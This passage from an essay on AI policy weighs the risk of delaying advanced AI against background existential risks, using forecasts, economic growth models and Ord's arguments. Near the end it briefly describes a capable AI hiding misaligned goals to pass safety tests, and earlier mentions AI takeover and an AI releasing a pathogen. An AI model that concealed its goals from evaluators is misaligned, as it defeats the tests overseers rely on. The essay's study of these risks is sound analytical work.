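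If Barnett is right and *f* is, say, 0.9, the threshold in the example rises from 2% to almost 20%, so a world with a 20% failure probability should launch almost at once. A nuclear war or pandemic that wiped out humanity before launch would leave no AI civilisation behind. Barnett does not use the argument this way himself. He thinks the very long-run effects of delay are too uncertain to guide policy, and would weigh the risk to people alive today against the benefits AI could bring them.

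A common objection is that AI successors might not be conscious. They could build an advanced civilisation that nobody experiences, which Bostrom described as "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks the objection wrongly assumes that only biological brains can produce moral value. But one can reject that assumption and still doubt that any particular AI would be conscious. If there were an even chance that AI successors had no experiences, and their future was otherwise worth 90% of a human one, *f* would be 0.45. The threshold would then be about 3.6%, and the best delay about 34 years.

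Dylan Richardson, replying to Barnett, questioned whether these minds would resemble ours at all. Their mental states might be brief and end with each task, making them unlikely to build a civilisation. They might also suffer, which would make *f* negative. If their suffering were as bad as a successful future would be good, *f* would be −1 and the threshold would fall to about 1%.

Toby Tremlett raised the more practical problem that someone could use AI to make a bioweapon that killed everyone before AI systems could maintain themselves. Power plants would then fail, and the AI would stop too. Barnett's argument applies only to failures in which capable AI outlives humanity, so *f* has to be an average over those failures and the ones in which neither survives.

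Even if capable AI survived, its values might differ from ours. Another commenter, Denkenberger, argued that a future run by AI is extremely unlikely to be worth exactly as much as one run by humans, and that even a tiny proportional difference would be enormous across the whole universe. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only briefly postpone the loss of human control. Denkenberger agreed that humans would probably lose control eventually, but said that even a small chance of keeping it would keep the stakes astronomical.

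Denkenberger is right about the stakes, but the best launch date depends on how much value would be lost in a takeover compared with a background catastrophe. Suppose a future run by AI is worth a tenth of one run by humans, and that humans have a 99% chance of eventually losing control even after a successful transition. Success is then worth 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.109, and an immediate takeover is worth 0.1. A war that left neither humans nor AI would lose all 0.109, about twelve times the 0.009 lost in a takeover, so the threshold would rise from 2% to about 24%. If a future run by AI were worth nothing, the threshold would stay at 2% however likely humans were to lose control later, because that risk would reduce the value of success by the same proportion at every launch date.

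## How much risk stagnation adds per decade

Ord's *The Precipice*, the best-known survey of the dangers facing humanity, puts the chance of existential catastrophe over a hundred years at about 1 in 6. Spread evenly, that is 0.18% a year, or 1.8% a decade. This total includes a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from AI, which is already part of the failure probability in the break-even rule, so using the total there would count AI risk twice. The other risks on Ord's list come to about 0.09% a year.

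Even 0.09% may be too high. The stagnation hazard covers only dangers that successful AI would remove, and more than half of the 0.09% comes from categories of risk that nobody can tell whether AI would remove. Ord gives a 1 in 30 chance to "unforeseen" human-made risks and 1 in 50 to "other" ones. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists the "other" risks as dystopian regimes, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Advanced AI might protect people from dangerous nanotechnology, but it might also help someone invent it.

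Some dangers would shrink even without advanced AI. If governments were going to start screening synthetic DNA orders in 2030 anyway, the pandemics that screening prevents would count toward the risk of delaying AI only until then.

### The main dangers in figures

Ord's numbers are one person's judgement. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurately predicting events a year or two ahead. The institute asked both groups to explain their forecasts and try to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

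Rose Hadshar and the institute list the tournament's median forecasts alongside Ord's estimates. The two are not quite comparable because Ord's estimates cover any permanent catastrophe up to 2120, while the tournament's forecasts cover only extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000. The table below converts both to hazard rates.

| Danger | Estimate by | Original figure | Per decade | Per year |
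|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | Ord | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0043% | 0.0006% | 0.00006% |
| Nuclear war | Ord | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.074% | 0.009% | 0.0009% |
| | Nuclear experts | 0.55% | 0.07% | 0.007% |
| Climate change and other environmental damage | Ord | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| Engineered pandemics | Ord | 3.3% | 0.34% | 0.034% |
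| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| | Biorisk experts | 1% | 0.13% | 0.013% |

Natural disasters are the only danger with a long record. Humans have existed for roughly 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of lasting this long would be about 2 in a billion, so the true rate must be very low.

Superforecasters and nuclear experts disagreed more about whether nuclear war would cause human extinction than about whether it would cause a catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and nuclear experts gave 8%. Their extinction forecasts differed by a factor of seven. The institute suggests that disagreement about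 nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight, may explain the larger gap. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Several pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, leaving people alive on remote islands and elsewhere in the south.

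The average over the century also overstates the danger in the next few years. Superforecasters put nuclear extinction risk at 0.001% by 2030, 0.01% by 2050 and 0.074% by 2100. Their annual risk is therefore about 0.0001% until 2030 and 0.0013% in the second half of the century, ten times as much. The annual risk in the nuclear experts' forecasts also rises, by a factor of three or four. If the forecasters are right about the timing, a short delay in the late 2020s would add less risk than the table implies.

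World events since 2022 might have changed that. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord (2024) argues that nuclear risk has risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race, and that climate risk is falling as countries bring emissions under control. One commenter replied that between 2014 and 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came to expect serious harm at lower temperatures, which could offset the progress on emissions. Even at twice Ord's estimate, climate risk would add only a few thousandths of a percentage point a year.

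Engineered pandemics matter far more, and estimates of their risk vary the most. Ord's estimate is about 330 times the superforecasters' median, and the biorisk experts' is 100 times that median. Bridget Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, notes that the experts expected fewer bioweapon attacks with at least 100,000 deaths by 2050 than the superforecasters did, yet gave a much higher chance of extinction. She suggests that some participants may not have connected their overall estimates to the specific ways a pandemic could start. Or the experts may have had in mind routes that the other questions missed, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself. If they meant an AI more advanced than today's, part of their 1% belongs in the failure probability, and counting it as a risk of waiting would treat a danger of advanced AI as a reason to build it sooner.

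Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, so their median could easily have come out differently.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The participants mostly agreed when they could use past data. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, notes that both groups gave reasonable forecasts for natural plagues, where there are centuries of records, but disagreed over events that have never happened. To estimate the chance of a global nuclear war or a pandemic built to kill everyone, a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give near misses and how hard it would be to reach the last survivors, and there is no agreed way to do either.

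Forecasters within each group also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts everyone's forecasts to yearly rates. For nuclear extinction, the forecast at the 95th percentile was nearly 6,000 times the one at the 5th. The median was 0.0013% a year, and the mean was sixteen times as high, at 0.021%.

Which average to use depends on the decision. For a one-year delay, someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the overall chance of a catastrophe in the coming year is then the average of the forecasters' estimates. But the mean is sensitive to outliers, and one participant's answer of 0.885% a year accounts for more than a quarter of it.

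The wording of the question may also matter. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a test in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, since experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking about probability. That is plausible, but nobody had tested the participants for this effect.

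There are reasons to distrust each group. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, which takes extinction risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may have been the most worried. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions about politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that they had done about equally well, which gives no reason to discard either set of forecasts.

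The superforecasters put total extinction risk by 2100 at 1%. That is about half a percentage point more than the sum of their medians for individual risks, which were 0.38% for AI and about 0.09% for nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters combined. Medians from separate questions need not add up, but the gap may mean that the superforecasters, like Ord, left room for dangers they could not name.

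### AI-assisted biology

The tournament ended before ChatGPT's release. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biosecurity and laboratory biology how likely a human-caused epidemic was. The median expert estimated 0.3% a year, or 3% a decade, rising to 1.5% a year, or 14% a decade, if large language models gained certain abilities. Most participants did not expect those abilities before 2030, but *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that AI had already reached some of them by the time the results came out.

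Most such epidemics would not destroy civilisation, so estimating the stagnation hazard from these figures requires guessing what share would be permanent catastrophes. The tournament's biorisk experts put the yearly chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.013%, about one twenty-third of the 0.3% baseline. If that share stayed the same while epidemics became five times as common, the extinction hazard would rise to about 0.064% a year. Using the superforecasters' estimate, it would be 0.0006% a year.

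Both calculations probably exaggerate the increase. A chatbot that helps an amateur grow a known virus makes ordinary outbreaks more likely, but it may do little to help someone design a pathogen that kills everyone. The experts also forecast that mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and safeguards on AI models would together bring the risk back close to the baseline, even without more advanced AI. A government that wants to delay advanced AI can therefore make the delay less risky by requiring both.

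### What stagnation itself might add

All these dangers exist whether or not the economy is growing. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that stagnation is dangerous in its own right because it could keep humanity at an unsustainable level of technology. He compares civilisation to a climber without ropes on a sheer cliff, who will eventually tire and fall if she stays where she is. A world that had stopped at the technology of the 1920s, for example, would have kept burning fossil fuels without modern alternatives.

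MacAskill thinks that stagnation could last a very long time. He points out that even if there is a 90% chance that it would last only a couple of centuries and a 10% chance that it would last ten thousand years, its expected length is over a thousand years. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, weighing the two cases separately gives a 26% chance of catastrophe, which is enormous. This is lower than the risk from a certain thousand years of stagnation, because most of the expected length comes from the unlikely case, in which civilisation would almost certainly be destroyed long before the ten thousand years ended.

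Delaying AI by a year adds only one year to the dangerous period, and the yearly hazard already covers that year's risk. The delay would add more risk only if it made stagnation last longer, or if the period grew more dangerous, as Bostrom expects it to when other powerful technologies arrive. Growth could also change the hazard by making societies richer and more willing to pay for safety, which economists have modelled in detail.

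Slow growth may make politics worse. The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that people become more tolerant and more committed to democracy when living standards are rising, and less so when living standards stall. When the economy isn't growing, one group can gain only at another's expense. Bostrom writes that one way a pause could go wrong is that a recession and lowered hopes lead people to see the world as a fight over limited resources, and conflict increases. McAleese adds that a poorer world might find it harder to hold back dangerous technologies.

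Nobody has measured how much stagnation would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe. As a rough test, suppose it doubled the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics. On the tournament experts' figures, that would add about 0.02 percentage points of risk a year. A one-year delay to AI seems very unlikely to have so large an effect, but several decades of falling incomes might.

A long decline could also end in a collapse from which people never recover. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the Stanford economist Charles Jones showed how a falling population could halt progress. In his model, people produce ideas, and ideas make everyone richer. If population shrinks by 1% a year, all the work that people will ever do adds up to only 100 years of work by today's population. Knowledge therefore approaches a ceiling, and living standards stagnate as the population dwindles,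 an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet.

The economist Robin Hanson also expects innovation to falter as population falls. He thinks it would recover once small, insular groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, grew large enough to replace the shrinking majority. That would make stagnation long but temporary, unless those groups permanently rejected new technology.

Either way, population would decline slowly. The United Nations' 2024 projections show world population growing until the 2080s. If it then shrank by 1% a year from about 10 billion, it would take more than 1,400 years to fall below the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. Falling population is a serious objection to giving up advanced AI forever, but it adds almost nothing to the risk of waiting ten years.

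### A delay that becomes permanent

Bostrom worries that a pause intended to be short might become a permanent ban, and he describes two ways this could happen. First, people tend to put off an unpleasant step when it is close, so they might postpone the launch each time the date arrived. Second, even if nobody procrastinated, the people in charge might always be healthy enough to benefit from waiting a few more decades. By the time those decades had passed, others would have replaced them, with their own reasons to wait.

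The danger of a pause becoming permanent depends heavily on who pauses. If a leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A tightly enforced international ban is more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. Bostrom also thinks the system for enforcing it might lead towards global totalitarianism. He thinks competition among several actors would probably prevent endless postponement.

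Much of the risk that a ban becomes permanent comes with the decision to impose it, however long it is meant to last, so it is better to compare this risk with the whole benefit of the delay than to add it to the yearly hazard. In the earlier example with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 87%. If a permanent ban counts as a total loss, the delay is worthwhile as long as the chance that the ban becomes permanent is below 8%. If a future without advanced AI would be worth half as much as a good outcome, the limit rises to about 19%.

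The values of *s* below therefore exclude permanent bans. A treaty with a fixed end date might have a low enough chance of becoming permanent, but a campaign that made the idea of superintelligence unacceptable might not.

### Whether progress is slowing

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, gives the strongest support to Thiel's claim that technology has stagnated since the 1970s. They treat economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. In the United States, research effort has increased 23-fold since the 1930s, but growth has not risen with it, so the growth each researcher produces must have fallen by a factor of about 41. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Bloom and his coauthors estimate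 that the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the economy growing at a constant rate.

Later work has challenged this interpretation. Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity has always risen by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. On his account, the growth rate falls even when each decade brings as much improvement as the last. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Teresa Fort and colleagues followed American firms' patents over 46 years. Patents per researcher had increased, and the link between patents and growth was fairly stable. But growth unrelated to patenting had weakened, which suggests that the slowdown has other causes.

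Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a firm can file more of them without inventing more. Still, neither side of this debate has found that progress has stopped. Bloom and his co-authors describe an economy that has kept growing by employing more and more researchers. It would stagnate only if research effort stopped growing.

Official statistics don't show stagnation either. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour grew at an annual rate of almost 5% in the third quarter of 2025. Compared with the same quarter a year earlier, it rose only about 2%, close to the average since the Second World War. Quarterly figures vary too much to show whether AI has begun to speed up the economy, but a country whose productivity grows by 2% a year is not stagnant in the sense that matters for extinction risk.

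### A world that paused at 2026 AI

AI systems in 2026 can solve open problems in mathematics, write large amounts of working software and speed up parts of biology. People could keep using them during a pause that froze their abilities. Larsen and Dean's proposal would move computing power from development to serving customers, so existing models would do more work.

In Jones's model, knowledge levels off because the number of researchers shrinks. But if companies can run more copies of a capable AI model each year, total research effort can keep growing while the population falls.

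The gain is limited if AI cannot do every part of the work. Suppose that people still have to do a tenth of each research project, such as running clinical trials or deciding which results to trust. The same number of researchers could finish at most ten times as many projects. Bloom and his co-authors estimate that research effort must double every 13 years to sustain growth, so a tenfold increase would sustain it for about 43 years. This is a generous upper limit, since it assumes that AI makes its whole share of the work almost free. But even a threefold increase would sustain growth for about 20 years, longer than most proposed pauses.

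A decade-long pause would therefore be unlikely to cause stagnation unless it also restricted the use of existing AI or set off a financial crisis among the companies that had invested in building more. The danger would instead be longer exposure to existing AI, which Bostrom notes more advanced systems might have helped to control. The study of AI-assisted epidemics suggests that this exposure could be the largest part of the harm from waiting if governments neglect safeguards.

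### Low, middle and high values

The estimates support a wide range for *s*. The last column of the table gives the break-even reduction for a failure probability of 20%.

| Value of *s* | Per year | Per decade | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.0008 points |
| Middle | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.024 points |
| High | 0.2% | 2% | 0.16 points |

The low value is close to 0.0012% a year, the sum of the superforecasters' medians for nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters. It suits someone who thinks a few people would survive almost anything and eventually rebuild. Its main weakness is that the tournament counted only extinction, so the value excludes the risk of a collapse that leaves a million people as foragers forever.

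For the middle value, the tournament experts' medians for nuclear war and pathogens give about 0.02% a year, and Ord's estimates for the non-AI dangers he names individually give 0.037%. Both figures are biased upward because they come from people who worry more than most about existential risk, and biased downward because they leave out unforeseen dangers.

One can reach the high value of 0.2% a year by starting with all of Ord's non-AI risk, 0.09% a year, and tripling the part from engineered pandemics. Ord writes that any of his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and AI assistance is a reason to think his pandemic estimate is too low. Tripling it brings the total to 0.16%, and the remaining 0.04% allows for worse politics in a stagnant world. One also has to assume that successful AI would remove all of these dangers, including the unforeseen ones.

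The hazard of 1% a year that made waiting barely worthwhile in the earlier example is five times the high value. At that rate, civilisation without advanced AI would have a 63% chance of permanent catastrophe within a century.

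## How technological growth changes the background risk

The break-even rule has so far used the same stagnation hazard every year, but the hazard changes as people invent new weapons and new protections. After a thirty-year wait for advanced AI, bioengineering might be far easier, vaccines might be far better, or both. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model whether faster progress in every technology at once makes an eventual catastrophe more or less likely.

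### Risk as time spent at each level

The starting assumption is that the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. Each level has its own dangers and protections, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens alongside the means to detect new diseases. The hazard may be higher or lower at the next level, but it is never zero.

If technology keeps advancing, the world passes through each level once. To find the total risk, one can therefore go through the levels instead of the years, multiply the hazard at each level by the time spent there, and add up the results. Write *h*(*A*) for the yearly hazard at technology level *A*, and *v*(*A*) for the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches that level. Then:

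*X* = ∫ *h* *dt* = ∫ *h*(*A*) × [1/*v*(*A*)] *dA*

Here *X* is the cumulative hazard, and the chance of surviving is e^(−*X*). The term 1/*v*(*A*) is the time spent per unit of technology, so doubling the speed through a range of technology levels halves the cumulative hazard from that range.

Suppose the world takes 50 years to pass through a range of technology levels in which the hazard is 0.1% a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.05, which gives a 4.9% risk of catastrophe. If the world passes through the same range in 25 years, the risk is about 2.5%. If it stagnates permanently within that range, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and the risk of catastrophe approaches 100%.

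Faster progress can raise risk in the short term even when it lowers total risk. If the annual risk is 0.1% for 25 years, then 0.3% for 25 years, and then almost zero, the total risk is about 9.5%. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level and cuts the total to 4.9%. But the faster world reaches the more dangerous level sooner, so its risk over the first 25 years is 4.9% instead of 2.5%. Someone who cared only about those years would want to slow down, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that concern for the short term can justify doing so.

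This example assumes that the hazard eventually falls far enough for lasting survival to be possible. If it never does, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain eventually, so a burst of progress cannot lower the chance of lasting survival. It can still make catastrophe happen sooner. A civilisation that stagnated at a hazard of 0.001% a year would last 100,000 years on average, while one that grew into a permanent hazard of 1% a year would then last about a century on average.

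In a forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, one commenter suspected that the argument fails if the peak in risk is high enough. In the model, however, a higher peak makes it more valuable to get past the peak quickly. The objection works if people could stop before the peak and live there in reasonable safety, or if moving faster would make the peak higher.

A more serious problem arises if some protections improve with time rather than with technology. Treaties, for example, may take years to negotiate however fast laboratories work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where *t* is time. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative hazard is finite. If it grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)^1.5, protections improve too slowly, the cumulative hazard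 is infinite, and the chance of lasting survival is zero. Their first result therefore requires everything that affects the hazard, including the protections, to speed up together.

### Why richer societies might become safer

So far, the model includes no reason for the hazard to ever fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous until now, people who speed it up may just be hoping the trend will reverse.

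Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that safety is a luxury. They imagine a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety, by banning risky production or paying to detect pandemics. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth so much that the planner gives up nothing, and the hazard rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing and a long future becomes more valuable, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and pollution in industrialising countries is a familiar example.

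In the model, civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if doubling consumption more than halves the benefit of one further unit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this realistic, and in their simulation doubling consumption cuts that benefit by about 65%. They set today's hazard at 0.1% a year, to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and choose other values so that the hazard peaks in about 25 years. With these values, civilisation's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it would skip just ten years of fairly low hazard.

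The prospect of faster growth also encourages safety spending before the growth arrives, since people have a better future to protect. But if technology improved by constant amounts, as Philippon argued productivity does, the hazard in this simulation would fall so slowly that catastrophe would still be certain eventually. This matters much less over a decade's delay than over thousands of years.

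The weakest assumption is that the planner chooses the best policy. The planner need not care much about the distant future, but has to balance consumption against safety correctly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if governments fail badly enough at this, faster growth could raise the total risk. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even if they discount the future at ordinary rates. If a government would still ignore a danger at twice its present income, reaching that income sooner may not make it safer.

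### When the danger comes from taking the step

The advantage of speed weakens for transition risks, since a fixed danger does not shrink when people take the step sooner.

To allow for other cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time it lasts, so the total hazard stays the same. Jones makes this assumption in his models of technological risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard and halves the time it lasts, so the total doubles. This might happen if faster progress left researchers less time to learn from each experiment before starting the next. If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total.

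If all the danger comes from making new technological advances, stopping altogether is safest, because the later advances never happen. This reverses the earlier result about stagnation.

Safety spending strengthens the case for acceleration. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens guards against accidents in every laboratory at once, so it costs less to protect two experiments done at the same time than two done a year apart. Once people have started paying for safety, this can make acceleration reduce total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model exaggerates this effect, because each laboratory has to buy some safeguards, such as protective equipment, for itself.

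In reality, both state risk and transition risk are present. Suppose that, at normal speed, developing a range of technology takes 50 years and carries a cumulative transition hazard of 0.02. Suppose also that the state risk during this period is 0.1% a year and that ζ is 2.

| Speed of progress | Hazard from states | Hazard from transitions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
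| Normal | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.070 |
| 1.6 times | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| Double | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.065 |
| Triple | 0.017 | 0.060 | 0.077 |

The safest speed of technological growth here is about 1.6 times normal. In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, beyond which they have to trade safety for wealth.

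In the table, a world that tripled its speed would be less safe than one that carried on as normal, so the result does not support a general case for speed. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business readers, tells executives that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun," even though it quotes the paper's statement that the safest growth rate can be finite.

### Whether progress brings the end forward

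Progress could leave humanity with fewer years, even if it makes each year better. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord imagines a burst of activity that moves science, the economy, institutions and moral norms one year ahead of where they would otherwise be. Whether the advance is good depends on what eventually ends humanity.

If humanity will end on a fixed date, for example when the sun burns out, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with one at the much higher quality of the final period. But if progress itself leads to the end, perhaps through the discovery of some easily made weapon, the end also comes a year sooner, and people lose a year at today's quality and get nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

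Ord does not claim that progress is bad, and he suggests a way that advancing it could still be worthwhile. If the final years would be ten times as good as present ones, a 10% chance that the end date is fixed is enough for advancing progress to break even. It gives up one present year for certain in exchange for a 10% chance of gaining a year worth ten times as much.

His example of a fatal invention is a transition risk. With a state risk, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, skipping a year also avoids that year's danger. At a hazard of 0.1%, this saves one-thousandth of the value of the future that would have followed, which outweighs the lost year only if that future is worth more than 1,000 present years. Skipping the year will therefore appeal to someone who expects civilisation to last for millions of years, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument suggests, but not to someone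 who expects it to last a few centuries.

One reply to Ord is that societies become unstable without steady growth. Ord finds this plausible, but says it might justify more growth at 2% a year and not at 5%. He also accepts that progress may be better than permanent stasis, since his argument is only about bringing progress forward. Another reply is that factory farming causes so much suffering that present years are bad overall, which would make skipping one a gain. Ord accepts that this could be correct, though few advocates of progress would want to rely on it.

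*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a response to Ord's argument, calls it powerful and agrees that the case for speeding up progress is much less clear for people who do not discount the future.

Ord thinks that advancing some kinds of progress relative to others may be easier to defend. If advancing everything would be harmful but advancing some parts would help, advancing the remaining parts must be even more harmful. He suggests that it might be worth speeding up moral and institutional progress, and even delaying scientific and economic progress.

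### From all technology to AI

*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, applies Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument to AI. It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty shortens the time we are exposed to AI's dangers. It concludes that slowing AI may be the biggest risk.

That would follow if AI's dangers were purely state risks, but in their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give building an AI with unknown but immediate effects as an example of a transition risk. Taking ten dangerous steps more quickly does not make each one safer, and may leave less time to learn between them. The paper also supports well-targeted measures against existential risk that do little to slow general progress. A limit on training more powerful models could qualify, as long as people could still use existing ones.

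In Gan's scenario of rapidly improving AI, half of the cumulative hazard comes from operating each model and half from advancing to the next. If developers took twice as long at every level but learned nothing extra about safety, the hazard from operation would double and the total risk would rise from 75% to 87.5%. By contrast, a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard while the first model is in use, and the knowledge gained cuts the subsequent hazard from 1.386 to 0.493.

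Delaying advanced AI would also slow general progress, because AI would accelerate every other technology. The stagnation hazard already includes much of this loss, since AI could remove dangers by speeding up the invention of vaccines and other protections. Adding a separate term for lost safety progress would count the same benefit twice.

Slow growth can also make waiting less dangerous, because people invent new weapons later. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about an early draft of the paper, expected that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard would fall almost to zero because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. Existing nuclear weapons make that too optimistic, but the hazard might at least stop rising. If it starts at 0.1% a year and grows by 2% a year with technology, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation before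 the peak, the risk over 50 years is 8.2%, compared with 4.9% if technology stands still and the hazard stays constant. Over ten years, the difference is only about 0.1 percentage points.

Stagnation during a temporary wait for safer AI can reduce risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would normally object that stagnation only postpones the more dangerous levels of technology, but if successful AI later removes the danger, the world never has to live through those levels unprotected. The benefit disappears if the same stagnation stops AI safety research or vaccine development.

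### Which technology arrives first

People can try to change the order in which technologies arrive instead of slowing all of them. *Progress studies vs longtermist EA some differences* describes this as accelerating changes that protect against catastrophe and slowing those that increase the danger. Its examples include making AI systems transparent enough to reveal when they try to deceive, and setting better rules for publishing biological research that others could misuse. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses the mathematician John von Neumann's doubts about prohibiting technologies, and argues that even several years of such reordering could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

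The same reasoning can favour developing AI sooner. McAleese argues that advanced AI could help people defend against dangerous new technologies. If a dangerous biological technology arrives first, people have to survive it without that help and then still go through the AI transition.

The strength of this argument depends on when the dangerous technology arrives. In the earlier example, waiting 46 years at a background hazard of 0.1% a year gave a 93.6% chance of a good outcome. Suppose a new biological technology arrives in year 20 and has a 5% chance of destroying civilisation unless advanced AI is already there to prevent it. Waiting 46 years then gives an 88.9% chance of a good outcome, compared with 90.8% for launching just before year 20 and 80% for launching today. In this case, it is better to launch AI before the technology arrives, but only after using most of the 20 years to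 make AI safer.

If the biological technology were only ten years away, launching AI just before it arrived would give 87.0%. It would then be better to accept the 5% risk and keep waiting, because AI would still be too dangerous. In this example, AI should come first only if the biological technology is more than about 14 years away. Slower general growth could help by delaying that technology. If it postponed the technology from year 20 to year 40 without slowing AI safety research, launching AI just before the new date would give 93.5%.

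These figures assume that successful AI would eliminate the biological danger. Faster, Please! reports that Aschenbrenner himself worries about superintelligence giving many people cheap access to new weapons. If AI removed only half of the 5% danger, launching just before year 20 would give 88.5%, slightly worse than waiting the full 46 years.

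## How much risk a year of delay removes

Most of the examples above assume that a year of waiting lowers the failure probability by 5% of its current value. Nobody has measured this rate, and guesses run from about 2% a year to more than 60%. If the failure probability is 20%, a year of delay would remove 0.4 percentage points at the low end and about 9 points at the high end. Some people doubt that a short delay would remove any meaningful risk.

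### What people could do with the time

Delay makes AI safer only if people use the extra time to reduce the risk. The most obvious use is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said he thinks this research will take more than a few months. He thinks developers will probably change how they build AI several times before they reach superintelligence, and they may have to stop more than once to repeat a training run with a different design. Safety measures also add time to development, which he compares to the way seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car.

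A delay can also help by letting people find out how dangerous a system is, even if the system becomes no safer. In one of Bostrom's models, developers have built an advanced AI but don't know how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. They give equal weight to seven probabilities between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test that the system is as likely to fail as it is to cause a catastrophe. By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers the developers' estimate to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%.

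Safety tests are useful only if they catch dangerous systems and the people in charge would postpone the launch after a bad result. Kokotajlo worries that a capable AI with the wrong goals would understand its situation and hide those goals until it no longer needed to. If such a system passed every test, developers could become more confident even though the risk had not fallen.

Governments and the public could use the time too. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish how they train their models, and wants other companies and countries to catch up with the leaders, so that no small group can use superintelligence to take power. If the failure probability covers every way the transition could end in permanent catastrophe, these changes also lower it. They depend on negotiation and legislation, which extra researchers can do little to speed up.

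### Calendar time and useful work

Two delays of the same length can contain very different amounts of safety work. One advocate of a two-year slowdown suggests that without it, people might have only a few months between AI automating AI research and having to hand the remaining safety work to AI systems. They might devote about 7% of their effort to safety during that time. A slowdown could give them two years at 70%, which is roughly ten times as long with ten times the share of effort, or a hundred times as much safety work.

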